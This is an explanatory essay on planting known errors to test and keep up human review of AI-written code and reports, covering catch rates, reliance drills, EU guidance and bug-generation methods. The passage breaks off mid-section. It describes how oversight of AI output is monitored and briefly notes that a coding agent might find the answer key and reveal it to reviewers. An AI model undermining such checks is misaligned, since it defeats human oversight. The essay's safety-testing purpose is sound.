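# Planting known errors to test and sustain human review of AI-generated work

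## Why missed errors are hard to see and what a planted error reveals

Error planting tests how well people check work. An organiser puts a known flaw into a program, a report or a medical image, records where it is, and sends the work through the usual review. The organiser can then see whether the reviewer found the flaw. The method now has a new use because people increasingly review AI-generated work, and nobody can directly count the errors they miss.

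The idea reached software testing in the 1970s. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a January 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits H. D. Mills with first suggesting that testers add known bugs to a program and estimate the total number of bugs from the share of planted ones they find, much as biologists estimate animal populations. Other fields also test inspectors with cases whose answers are known. Airport screeners see images of bombs that are not in the bag, and forensic examiners in Houston receive mock cases among the real ones.

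### What the reviewer faces

A software engineer who reviews AI-written code has a lot to read before accepting each change or sending it back. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. In the leading open-source AI projects that the paper analyzed, code output was rising while human reviewers left fewer comments per line. Fewer comments could mean that the code has improved or that people are reading less of it, and the counts alone don't show which. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

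The job is also hard for reasons that have little to do with diligence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the demands on someone who oversees an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps without direction. While trying to finish a task of their own, they must judge each step the agent proposes, keep its whole plan in mind and foresee what could go wrong, as new material arrives faster than they can read it. After enough requests for permission, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". This position paper rests partly on developers' own accounts of their work, but the pattern has a long research history.

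Much of that history concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithms in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated system did not detect it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong automated recommendation. An engineer who skips a file because the automatic checker didn't flag it risks an omission error, and one who accepts a faulty fix because the AI proposed it makes a commission error.

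*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found automation bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals, and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Those studies predate modern language models. For newer systems, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

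AI may not be the only reason reviewers miss errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. People rely on advice when they are uncertain, and AI systems now supply a lot of it.

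When a reviewer raises few objections, the AI system may be doing good work or the reviewer may have stopped looking. The two are harder to tell apart when the AI is better, because a reviewer who meets one flaw in several hundred items has few chances to show that they are still reading.

### Six flags in a hundred items

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 short reports written by an AI system, flags six as flawed and approves the other 94. A colleague examines the six and agrees that each contains a real error. This doesn't show how many of the 94 approved reports are also flawed.

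Nobody can work this out from the flags. If the reviewer catches every error, there were six flawed reports and none got through. A reviewer who catches half would also produce six flags from a batch with twelve flawed reports, and six would have got through. At one in ten, the batch held 60 flawed reports and the reviewer approved 54 of them. The relation is simple:

correct flags = catch rate × number of flawed items

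The catch rate is the share of errors of a stated kind that reviewers detect. Here reviewers caught six errors, but the total number of errors and the catch rate are both unknown. Any catch rate from 6% (if every report is flawed) to 100% fits the evidence equally well.

Studying the flags more closely does not reveal missed errors, because those are in the items nobody flagged. For example, *To Err Is Human* (2025) tests an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The researchers checked 316 of the tool's flags by hand, across 60 papers, to learn how often they were right. They had no list of the mistakes the tool had missed, so they inserted 90 mistakes of their own into 15 papers and counted how many the tool found.

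An organisation could have a second person review everything again, but this doubles the cost, and the second reviewer misses things too. It could also wait for the missed errors to do damage, as medicine sometimes does systematically. Breast-screening programmes count interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. Sánchez reports the figures from MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening, and another 1.55 per 1,000 appeared later. Dividing 6.4 by the sum of the two gives the trial's reported sensitivity of 80.5%. The researchers could calculate it only after the interval had passed and the missed cancers had appeared.

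Few reviewers of AI-written work have a follow-up system like that. A bug may never surface, or may surface years later, when nobody connects it to the person who approved the code. Even in hospitals, misses can stay hidden when no one collects them. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a commercial model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez notes that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis episodes. Clinicians couldn't see this pattern because they had seen the model's alerts one patient at a time.

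Software testers have long known that they cannot measure the bugs they have not found. *Testing and Bug Discovery*, a set of Harvey Mudd College course notes, says they therefore need a measurable surrogate that tracks the undiscovered bugs. The notes discuss two candidates, the share of test cases a program has passed and the share of its code that the tests run. For human review, the obvious surrogates are approval rates and time spent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. That is a sensible warning sign, but a person can spend ten minutes on a file and still miss the bug in it.

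### How a planted error supplies the denominator

A planted error is a flaw that someone deliberately puts into work under review after recording what and where it will be. A natural error is one that the AI system or author made unintentionally. Unlike with natural errors, the organiser knows how many planted errors there are.

Suppose the organiser had mixed 20 more reports, each with one planted error, into the 100, and the reviewer flagged ten of those 20. The catch rate would be 50%. The organiser couldn't calculate this rate from flags on ordinary work, because the total number of errors there is unknown. If the reviewer catches natural errors at the same rate, the six confirmed flags point to about twelve flawed reports in the original 100, six of which the reviewer approved.

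The estimate depends on that "if". Researchers on testing would call it a question of transfer, meaning whether a catch rate measured on planted errors also holds for natural ones. A reviewer who spots half of all altered dates may spot far fewer gaps in an argument, so a catch rate means little until the organiser states what kind of error it covers. Twenty errors are also a small sample. Ten catches out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 70%, which would put the number of flawed reports between roughly nine and 20.

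If every item in the test contained a planted error, a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate without being able to tell good work from bad. The organiser therefore also needs clean items, which have no planted error and no known flaw. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean items that reviewers wrongly mark as flawed. A clean item may still contain an error the AI made that nobody has noticed, so someone has to check each complaint about a clean item before counting it as a false alarm.

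False alarms can change the answer completely. Suppose this time that no colleague had confirmed the six flags, and that the reviewer had wrongly flagged two out of 40 clean items, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Let N be the number of flawed reports in the hundred. The reviewer should then flag half of the flawed reports and one in 20 of the sound ones:

0.5 × N + 0.05 × (100 − N) = 6

The solution is about 2.2, so the same six flags that implied twelve flawed reports now imply about two, and most of the flags are mistakes. An organisation that records only catches could not tell these situations apart.

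Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, asks users for permission before it runs commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic notes that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, in which case nearly all of those approvals were correct. The approval rate alone therefore cannot show whether users are judging each request or approving by reflex. To test this, the company commissioned a study in which a vendor replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may guard their own files more carefully.

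A missed planted error does not prove automation bias. The reviewer may lack the knowledge to recognise the flaw, and would have missed it in a colleague's work too. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes secretly worsening AI advice to see whether its user notices. Its definition of over-reliance accounts for this problem by covering only people who try to follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved more effectively alone. An organisation therefore also needs to know how the same people perform without the AI to establish that they are over-reliant.

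### Measuring reviewers, keeping them alert and testing AI critics

People plant errors to measure how well reviewers do, to keep reviewers alert, or to build test sets for AI critics, which are models that write comments pointing out flaws in a piece of work. People often confuse these three purposes.

The Houston forensic laboratory's programme is mainly for measurement. Since 2015 its staff have made mock case evidence and added it to the normal workflow, aiming for 5% of each section's output from the previous year. CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, says the programme's biggest advantage is that the correct answers are known, unlike in ordinary casework. The examiners do not know which cases are tests, so they handle the tests like any other case. Material planted for measurement should resemble real work as closely as possible, and there should be enough of it to give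 a stable rate.

Airport security uses planted threats both to keep screeners attentive and to measure their performance. When the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced machines that insert fictional weapons into X-ray images, officials hoped to make screeners more diligent and to record their responses, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). The Transportation Security Administration's later description, *Covert Testing*, likewise says that the images can appear in any bag at any hour and that the agency uses the results to evaluate officers and tailor their training.

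Researchers can test AI critics on planted errors outside a live workplace. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not measure false positives, so it is unclear whether the best system was discerning or flagged nearly everything.

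A design that suits one of these purposes can be poor for another, most clearly in how difficult its errors are to find. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers and graded them from subtle to blatant. Three of the stronger systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest found fewer than 5% even of the blatant ones. Ranking good critics requires the subtle errors, because a test they all pass can't show which are better.

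Errors that any careful reader would notice are better than extremely subtle ones for testing whether a reviewer is still paying attention late on a Friday. If the organiser plants 20 extremely subtle errors, a rested reviewer might catch two and an exhausted one might catch one, so the organiser learns that the errors are hard but almost nothing about vigilance. If the 20 errors are easy to notice, the rested reviewer might catch 18 and the exhausted one seven. Anthropic's choice of a clearly dangerous command makes sense for the same reason, since a tester who approved it had more likely failed to read it than failed to understand it.

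The purpose of a test also affects what should be kept secret and when reviewers should get feedback. Litvak published the papers and the list of errors so that others could build on them, which helps a shared benchmark but would ruin a covert test of staff. An organiser who wants to keep reviewers alert has good reason to tell them about a miss straight away, but one who wants a clean measurement should wait, because a reviewer who has just heard about a miss will probably read the next few items more carefully than usual.

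The difficulty of a planted error matters more when a miss triggers action. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output, and they suggest that a miss could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining. That is reasonable if an attentive person would catch the canary. But if the errors come from a hard test set for AI critics, attentive reviewers would miss them too and be given breaks they don't need.

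## Deciding whether to plant errors and setting the safeguards

If a reviewer misses an error planted in live work and nothing else stops it, a patient may receive wrong advice or a customer may install broken software. An organisation therefore has to decide whether a live test is worth the risk, and what will stop the error if the reviewer doesn't.

### The reliance drill

Hunter and colleagues describe a procedure for running reliance drills. They count a user as over-relying as soon as the user tries to follow the worse advice. This makes the drills safer, because the organiser knows the result when a doctor presses "send" and can still stop the message.

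In the first of the procedure's five steps, the organiser decides what counts as worse output from the AI and how to produce it. If people normally get a task completely right and a small slip would ruin it, a small planted error is enough. If speed also matters, a quick answer with a minor flaw may be better than a slow and perfect one, so the planted error has to be bad enough to outweigh the time saved. When nobody can set that threshold in advance, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting errors of varying severity and seeing which ones people let through.

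The second step is to assess the risk. An unannounced drill during normal work shows how people really behave, while a drill in a training environment is safer but less realistic. The choice depends on how confident the organiser is that they can end the drill before it causes serious harm. They should be less confident when people work under time pressure, when decisions are open-ended or irreversible, or when there are few other checks.

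The third step is to run the drill, and the fourth is to look for collateral harm. The organiser undoes anything the faulty advice caused, watches for damage to morale and debriefs the people involved. Some may have become too suspicious of AI, or may have switched to outside AI tools that nobody monitors. The fifth step is to correct over-reliance, starting with a simple warning and moving to a course for people who keep missing errors. If many people miss errors, the organisation should change the process, for example by adding fail-safes, or in an extreme case stop using the AI.

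Hunter and colleagues illustrate this with doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients. In about one in a thousand emails, the AI would insert a small piece of false medical information. The system would flag any doctor who tried to send it and block outgoing emails during the drill. Doctors could suspend drills when a patient needed an urgent reply. Hunter and colleagues also suggest that managers time drills to avoid critical tasks.

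A doctor who sends 40 such emails a day would meet a planted error about once every five weeks. That is a light burden, but nine or ten results a year are too few to show much about any one doctor. Blocking all outgoing email would also delay replies to other patients, so it would be better to hold only the altered message. The example is hypothetical, and the paper reports no results from a real drill, although it outlines a trial that could test whether drills work.

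### What regulators suggest and what the law requires

European data protection regulators now suggest similar exercises, mostly under other names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends "awareness checkpoints", short tasks that make an operator pay attention again, and gives simulated anomalies as one example. The recommendation is modeled on the airport practice of showing screeners fictional threats.

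The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists regular "red team" anomaly injections, with a record of how accurately and quickly operators respond, but only when the test would not harm operators' performance or affect individuals. EU institutions can use the checklist to assess themselves, but the EDPS says it is not a formal compliance tool.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, borrows the term "mystery shopping" from retail, where companies send pretend customers into their own shops. An organisation would repeatedly introduce misleading data or AI outputs and check that the human assessor notices. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) announced the finished guidance in July. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK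 Information Commissioner's Office's guidance on AI, lists mystery shopping under "options to consider", not among the measures it expects organisations to take. The EDPS checklist, the Dutch draft and the British guidance each describe the exercise in only a sentence or two and report no results from anyone who has tried it.

The EU AI Act does not require planted errors. Its Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must supply them in a way that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret their output, override it, stop the system and "remain aware" of automation bias.

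Hunter and colleagues cite Article 14 of the AI Act as a legal incentive for reliance drills, but it neither requires nor forbids testing overseers or measuring their catch rate. The Parliament Magazine's opinion piece *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, written while the law was still a proposal, called for compulsory randomised trials of human oversight, but Article 14 doesn't require them.

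The rules for high-risk systems have also been delayed. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, a 2026 amendment moved the start date for many of them, including those for hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into other products.

Legal scholars disagree more about how anyone could enforce the AI Act than about its text. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14 places the duty on providers, although the organisation that uses a system controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload and training. Article 26(2) requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. They argue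 that because the Act requires *effective* oversight, providers should have to check whether their measures work. They describe empirical testing as a potential "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will require such costly testing for every high-risk system.

A single decision can rarely prove automation bias. A series of planted errors would give an investigator repeated observations of reviewers to compare with the same reviewers' unaided work.

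Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with empirical tests. With a checklist, an auditor can quickly confirm that an overseer has heard of automation bias. Testing whether the overseer catches wrong outputs is much more informative, but it takes expertise, and the results may not apply to another workplace or to the next version of the system. They suggest combining the two, with empirical tests where a checklist leaves doubt. An organisation could follow this advice by planting errors only in the reviews where a missed error would matter most.

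### Choosing a setting and telling reviewers

A test environment is the right choice whenever a missed error could cause irreversible harm. Hunter and colleagues would never run a live drill in nuclear command and control. For military operators who use AI to spot threats, they propose long sessions in a training environment, so the test still includes the strain of staying alert for hours.

A useful middle option for less dangerous work is for the organiser to plant an error in a copy of a finished report and put the copy in the ordinary review queue, where approving it has no effect. The reviewer has the usual screen and workload, and the genuine report has already been through review. The mock cases in the Houston forensic laboratory offer similar protection because no real defendant depends on them. Using copies works less well when reviewers recognise old reports or normally discuss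 questions with the author, and it takes up reviewers' time with work that nobody needs.

Planting the error in the genuine item avoids that duplication and is harder to spot, but it makes the organiser responsible for removing the error afterwards. This approach makes sense only if the organiser can't answer the question using a test environment or a copy.

Reviewers should know that the programme exists. The organiser can explain its purpose, who will see the results and what happens when a reviewer misses an error, without revealing when or where the planted errors will appear. Some people will read more carefully once they know, which may raise the measured catch rate. In a permanent programme, however, reviewers always work with this knowledge, so the rate reflects normal working conditions.

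A completely secret test gives a better picture of how reviewers usually work, but probably only once. Reviewers who discover it may start treating every odd result as a trick and wonder what else their employer hasn't told them.

Telling staff about a programme is different from getting their consent. Employees can't easily refuse something that has become a condition of the job, so the organiser should agree the rules with them or their representatives before the programme starts. Research for publication needs a separate ethics review, and people should be free to keep their data out of the research. If the reviewers work for another organisation, someone with authority there must also agree to the programme.

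### Keeping the key and removing the errors

A well-known experiment on Linux was run without that agreement. In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, tested whether maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, would accept patches that looked helpful but introduced security flaws. They sent the patches under invented identities and didn't ask the maintainers for permission. They said they warned the maintainers before any flawed patch entered the kernel. The university's ethics board had decided that the work was not research on human subjects.

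In April 2021 a student from the same group sent more patches, which maintainers found faulty. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suspected another experiment. The group denied it, but he barred contributions from the university. Developers then re-examined more than 400 earlier patches from the university and found most of them sound. The researchers withdrew their paper.

The maintainers had good reason to be angry about the deception, but the experiment was also badly designed. The main safeguard against a maintainer accepting a flawed patch was a timely email from the researchers. Nobody inside the project had a list of the planted flaws, so once the maintainers lost trust in the source, they couldn't quickly tell an experiment from ordinary bad work and had to check everything.

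A trusted person inside the organisation should hold the key, which is the record of every planted error. For each error, it should give the original item, the altered version, the error's exact location and the deadline for removing it. At least two people need access, so that an illness doesn't leave an error in place, and one of them should be reachable whenever an error is live. None of them should be reviewing the work. The key should also be inaccessible to the AI system, because a coding agent that can search the company's files might find it and mention it to the reviewer.

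An automatic block should stop any planted error that reviewers miss, so that nobody has to remember to remove it. An email server can hold a message that carries a hidden identifier, and a code repository can block a change that contains the altered file. In data labelling, the system can remove planted items before anyone trains a model on the results. Before planting any errors, the organiser should confirm that the block stops a harmless marker, such as a misspelled word.

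To recall a planted error, the organiser has to stop the item, restore the original, search for copies and tell everyone who saw the error what the correct version is. Someone may already have pasted a false paragraph into a presentation, or another AI agent may have built on the faulty code. The debriefing matters even when the system has blocked the message, because a doctor who believed a false statement about a drug could repeat it to the next patient in person.

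Catching the error can cause problems too. A reviewer who finds it on the first page may reject the whole report without reading the rest, so the restored report needs a full review. If the reviewer reports a planted bug and a colleague starts fixing it, the keyholder needs to step in before the colleague wastes much time.

### Training, discipline and what reviewers learn

Data labelling has long used tests with known answers. Companies that pay people to label images or text often mix in "gold questions", whose correct labels they already have, and stop giving work to people who get too many wrong. This costs little and usually doesn't harm the finished data, but it gives labellers a reason to look for the test items. Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in 2018 that labellers who worked together could identify likely gold questions, because a company has a limited supply and must reuse them.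 Labellers could then concentrate on those questions and rush through the rest.

The answer key may be wrong. If one gold answer in 20 is incorrect, a labeller who is always right will score 95%, while one who happens to share the key's mistakes can score higher. An honest labeller could lose their income as a result. Anyone who loses marks on a planted item should be able to see the answer and challenge it, and the organiser should then retire the item.

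Simulated phishing emails are probably the closest large-scale precedent for reliance drills. Companies send staff fake scam emails, and people who click a link usually see a training page. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed an eight-month randomised experiment that ran ten simulated campaigns on more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. They concluded that both this training and annual security courses offered limited value. Witts, in *Phishing Training Falls Short*, puts the reduction in phishing rates at 1.7%.

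One reason may be that people barely looked at the lesson. According to HR Dive, about 75% of employees spent a minute or less on the training material, and a third closed the page without engaging with it. The University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training* reports that employees who completed interactive sessions did better in later tests than those who had static material. But people who finish a session may be more careful to begin with, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

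An earlier field study, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun's *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that the training shown after a click could even make people more susceptible to phishing. Planted errors may still help reviewers, whose job is to look for mistakes, whereas most employees open emails to do something else. But these results show that an organiser can't assume a warning after a miss will teach anyone anything. Hunter and colleagues suggest such a warning as the first response, so an organisation that adopts it should check whether catch rates later improve.

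Punishing reviewers is riskier. The Dutch draft describes employment offices in Poland where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made to its data. Staff feared punishment for errors and rarely went against the algorithm. Penalties for missed planted errors might have the opposite effect and lead reviewers to flag anything doubtful, which would raise the catch rate without improving their judgement.

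Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says assessors should not be punished for making a mistake, although organisations must still be able to judge the quality of their work. The EDPS recommends investigating why a failure happened before blaming the operator. If a controller misses a critical alert, for example, the organisation should ask why there were so many alerts. A sensible rule is to share individual results privately with each reviewer for coaching and give managers the team's results. Repeated misses may still mean someone can't do the job safely, but the organisation should confirm this through a separate assessment and tell reviewers in advance that repeated misses could lead to one.

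### Objections to planting errors

Some people object to deceiving colleagues at all, because reviewers normally trust their colleagues not to give them false material and a drill deliberately breaks that trust. Telling reviewers in advance that some errors will be planted answers much of this objection, since they have then agreed to the practice or at least been warned. Advance notice doesn't protect patients or customers, who have no part in the agreement. The only adequate safeguard for them is to make sure that planted errors never reach them.

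A test can have cruel content even when staff know that tests happen. In December 2020 the web company GoDaddy sent employees a phishing test that promised a holiday bonus, and later apologised. An organiser can avoid this by leaving pay, job losses and personal emergencies out of planted material.

Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that people may become anxious if they think someone could trick them at any moment. They propose monitoring morale and debriefing people after each drill. A low rate of planted errors, private results and the option to suspend drills should also help, though none of this guarantees that people will feel at ease. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can also make assessors less willing to question an algorithm openly, which would defeat the purpose of the programme. Organisers therefore need to ask reviewers whether this is happening, preferably through someone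 who doesn't manage them.

Reviewers may also become too distrustful of AI. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that attempts to prevent automation bias can lead people to reject good outputs, harming the organisation and the people its decisions affect. Suppose 20 of 1,000 AI-written reports are flawed, and a drill raises a reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 70%. The reviewer now catches four more flawed reports. If the false-alarm rate also rises from 2% to 8%, the reviewer rejects about 59 more sound ones.

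That might be a good tradeoff for surgical instructions but a terrible one for routine letters. Debriefing can remind people that the AI is often right, as Hunter and colleagues recommend, but you can only tell whether they have started rejecting too much by checking how they judge correct items.

### When not to plant errors in live work

An organiser should use a test environment, or not run the test, if any of the following is true:

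- A missed error could cause serious or irreversible harm before anyone could stop it.
- The only thing between the error and the outside world is the reviewer, or someone's promise to step in.
- Nobody has tested the block that is supposed to stop a missed error.
- The organiser can't trace and correct copies, for example because the work is public or other AI systems use it straight away.
- Reviewers don't know that the programme exists, or they work for an organisation that hasn't agreed to it.
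- Reviewers can't suspend the test in an emergency.
- No keyholder is available while the error is live.
- Managers plan to punish people for individual misses.
- Nobody has time to debrief the reviewer and review the restored work.
- A test environment or an altered copy would answer the same question.

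## Making errors that resemble those in real work

The easiest ways to make errors tend to produce simple ones that resemble one another, while more lifelike errors take more computing or more of an expert's time. Whatever the method, the organiser has to confirm that each error is real, judge how hard it is to find, and remove any sign that someone planted it.

### Three errors in one short function

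Suppose an AI system writes a Python function for a school from this specification:

*Return the share of exam scores that reach the pass mark. A score equal to the mark is a pass. Leave out scores above 100, which are typing errors. If no scores remain, return None.*

A correct version could look like this:

```python
def pass_rate(scores, pass_mark):
    valid = [s for s in scores if s <= 100]
    if not valid:
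        return None
    passed = [s for s in valid if s >= pass_mark]
    return len(passed) / len(valid)
```

Suppose a function uses `>=` to calculate the share of students who reach the pass mark. The organiser can replace `>=` with `>` to make a mutant, a copy of a program with one small mechanical change. With a pass mark of 50, a student who scores exactly 50 now fails. A test with scores of 50 and 70 exposes the error, because the correct function returns 1 and the mutant returns 0.5. A test with scores of 40 and 70 doesn't, because both versions return 0.5.

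The organiser can also remove the handling of an edge case, an unusual input that the code must still handle. If the organiser deletes the `if not valid` line and the one below it, the function still works for any class with valid scores but divides by zero and crashes when there are none. A test with an empty list exposes this error. A reader can also find it without running the code, by asking what happens when `len(valid)` is zero.

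To plant a missing requirement, the organiser removes the rule about scores above 100 from the code. Given a 40 and a mistyped 700, the function now returns 0.5 instead of 0, yet nothing in the remaining code looks wrong. Tests written from the code will probably pass, since it contains no hint of the rule. To catch the error, a reviewer has to compare the function with the specification one requirement at a time, or run a test based on the specification.

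An organisation that plants only mutants would learn whether its reviewers read comparisons closely, but not whether they ever open the specification.

### Where planted errors come from

An expert can make any of these errors by hand, picking a flaw that would matter and fitting it into the surrounding work, as OpenAI's contractors did when the company tested AI critics on tampered code. Hand editing also works for reports and medical readings. But each error takes an expert's time, and experts plant only the errors they think of, which may be mistakes that people make but AI systems rarely make.

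Mutants are easy to produce because a program makes them. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) built training exercises for AI coding agents by adding bugs to 128 open-source Python projects. They created some of the bugs with 13 kinds of mechanical change, such as removing a loop or swapping the two branches of an "if" statement.

Mechanical changes leave out many ordinary mistakes. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether AI models can fix a bug without rewriting the code around it, compares the standard changes in two mutation tools with its own list of 23 kinds of defect. The tools cover only ten of them. They miss, for example, incomplete checks and conflicts between versions of a software library. In an early pilot, leading models scored at least 90% on mechanical bugs, so the bugs were too easy to distinguish between models.

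Asking an AI model to insert a flaw takes nearly as little effort, and the model can use the specification to choose a plausible mistake, but it may keep choosing the same one. Yang and colleagues suggested several types of bug in their prompt, but in spot checks most of the results were simple mix-ups between variables. *BugGen 2.0* (2026), a system for planting bugs in computer-chip designs, addresses this by having fixed algorithms choose where each bug goes and check the result. The model rewrites only the chosen part.

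A model can also produce errors by accident. Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Synth*, hid the body of a function or class, had a model write it again from the description and the surrounding code, and kept the versions that failed at least one test. In one example, the new code did not handle invalid data. In another, it called a library function similar to the right one but with slightly different output. Such errors are probably the closest to those a reviewer of AI-written code meets, because the model made them while writing code that was meant to work.

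In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent add features to existing projects and kept the results that broke a test. The mix of bug types was close to that in real projects. When they asked the agent to insert bugs on purpose, most involved faulty record-keeping inside the program or unintended changes to shared data.

Collecting a model's accidental errors can take much more computation than inserting errors deliberately. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how many tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, several of these methods used. Feature-building used about 2.3 million tokens per bug, compared with 35,000 to 63,000 for rewriting and 4,000 to 10,000 for direct insertion. Rewriting also produces only bugs that a test detects, and a model that writes very good code will produce few of them.

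An organiser could easily neglect omissions, though deleting needed text takes only seconds. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (Nirujan et al., 2026) describes an initial study of 80 summaries, in which about 48% had missing information and 12% had invented content. An organiser who planted only false statements in such summaries would leave out the more common failure. Deletions can't show whether reviewers notice false statements, so a programme for reports needs both kinds of error.

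Finally, an organisation can reuse errors that its reviewers or customers have already found. These errors are realistic because they occurred in real work. But the supply is limited, reviewers may remember them, and they don't include errors that everybody missed.

Reusing old bugs can also take a lot of work. Yang and colleagues estimate that preparing 11 past bugs from Flask, a tool for building websites, in their original settings took 38 hours. Putting an old bug into the current code is quicker, but simply undoing the fix usually fails because the surrounding code has changed. When they had a model undo the fixes, it recreated 92 of 100 bugs in a trial.

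Chen and colleagues produced still more bugs by training a model on 13,407 reversed fixes to introduce similar ones into new code. They generated 200 candidates per file, and 88% of the usable ones were distinct, compared with 62% for a general model simply asked to insert bugs.

The figures from Yang and colleagues show how costs compare for code. The researchers counted a candidate as usable if it broke at least one test that had previously passed. The last column is the cost per candidate divided by the share of candidates that were usable.

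| Method | Usable candidates | Median lines changed | Cost per candidate | Cost per usable bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical change | 40% | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Model inserts a bug | 56% | 3 | 0.38 cents | 0.7 cents |
| Model rewrites a function | 35% | 24 | 3.93 cents | 11 cents |
| Model undoes a past fix | 34% | 14 | 5.53 cents | 16 cents |

These costs exclude about 20 hours of human work on the whole collection. Even so, 16 cents is trivial compared with the cost of an expert's time to check a bug, so a programme that needs a few dozen errors has little reason to choose the cheapest method. For AI-written code, the best defaults are rewriting and past errors, plus hand-made omissions. Reports have no test suite to pick out a model's accidental failures, so the organiser will depend more on past errors, deletions and expert edits for them.

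### Confirming that the flaw is real and discoverable

Some changes that look like errors are harmless. In the school's function, replacing `s <= 100` with `s < 101` makes no difference if every score is a whole number. Software testers call this an equivalent mutant, and no general procedure can identify every case. If the organiser plants one, a reviewer who correctly approves the code will be marked as missing an error.

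The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* avoids equivalent mutants by keeping a bug only if the altered program fails a test. When a bug spans several lines, the researchers also check that fixing only some of them isn't enough. Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026), in *Tricky²*, checked only that their altered programs had valid syntax and compiled. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a plausible flaw, so some of their planted bugs may not be bugs.

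A test's answer key can also be wrong. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for reviewers of chip designs, most AI models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one source until the researchers audited the simulations used as the answer key.

A bug that fails the project's ordinary tests is a poor choice for measuring human review, because those tests would normally stop it before anyone read the code. The organiser should keep a private test that exposes the bug and confirm that the bug passes every check that runs before review. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which plants bugs in machine-learning code, marks some of them as silent because they lower the score on the final test data without changing the score on the validation data.

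Suppose a report says that a drug trial had 212 patients and the organiser changes this to 221. A reviewer can catch the change only if another part of the report gives the correct number or the reviewer has the trial data. One person should therefore confirm the planted error against the original, and another, who doesn't know the answer, should try to find it using only what reviewers will receive. If the second person fails even with plenty of time and a hint about the type of error, the organiser should drop the error or give reviewers more material.

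Planted omissions need particular care because the reviewer must have some reason to expect the missing text, such as a specification or a journal's list of what authors must report. If someone deletes an interesting but optional remark, a reviewer who doesn't ask for it has done nothing wrong.

The original work may contain errors before any are planted. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* inspected repairs that passed the tests but changed more than they needed to. In 1.9% of them, the extra change fixed a real bug in the supposedly correct program. An organiser should look for such bugs before using the original as a clean item.

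### Grading difficulty and severity

Litvak found it hard to set the difficulty of the errors while building the benchmark of psychology papers, which was published in November 2026. Working with Claude, Litvak first drew up 62 categories of error, from statistical mistakes to unjustified causal claims, and then planted ten errors in each paper. The first errors were so basic that AI systems found them too easily for the benchmark to be useful.

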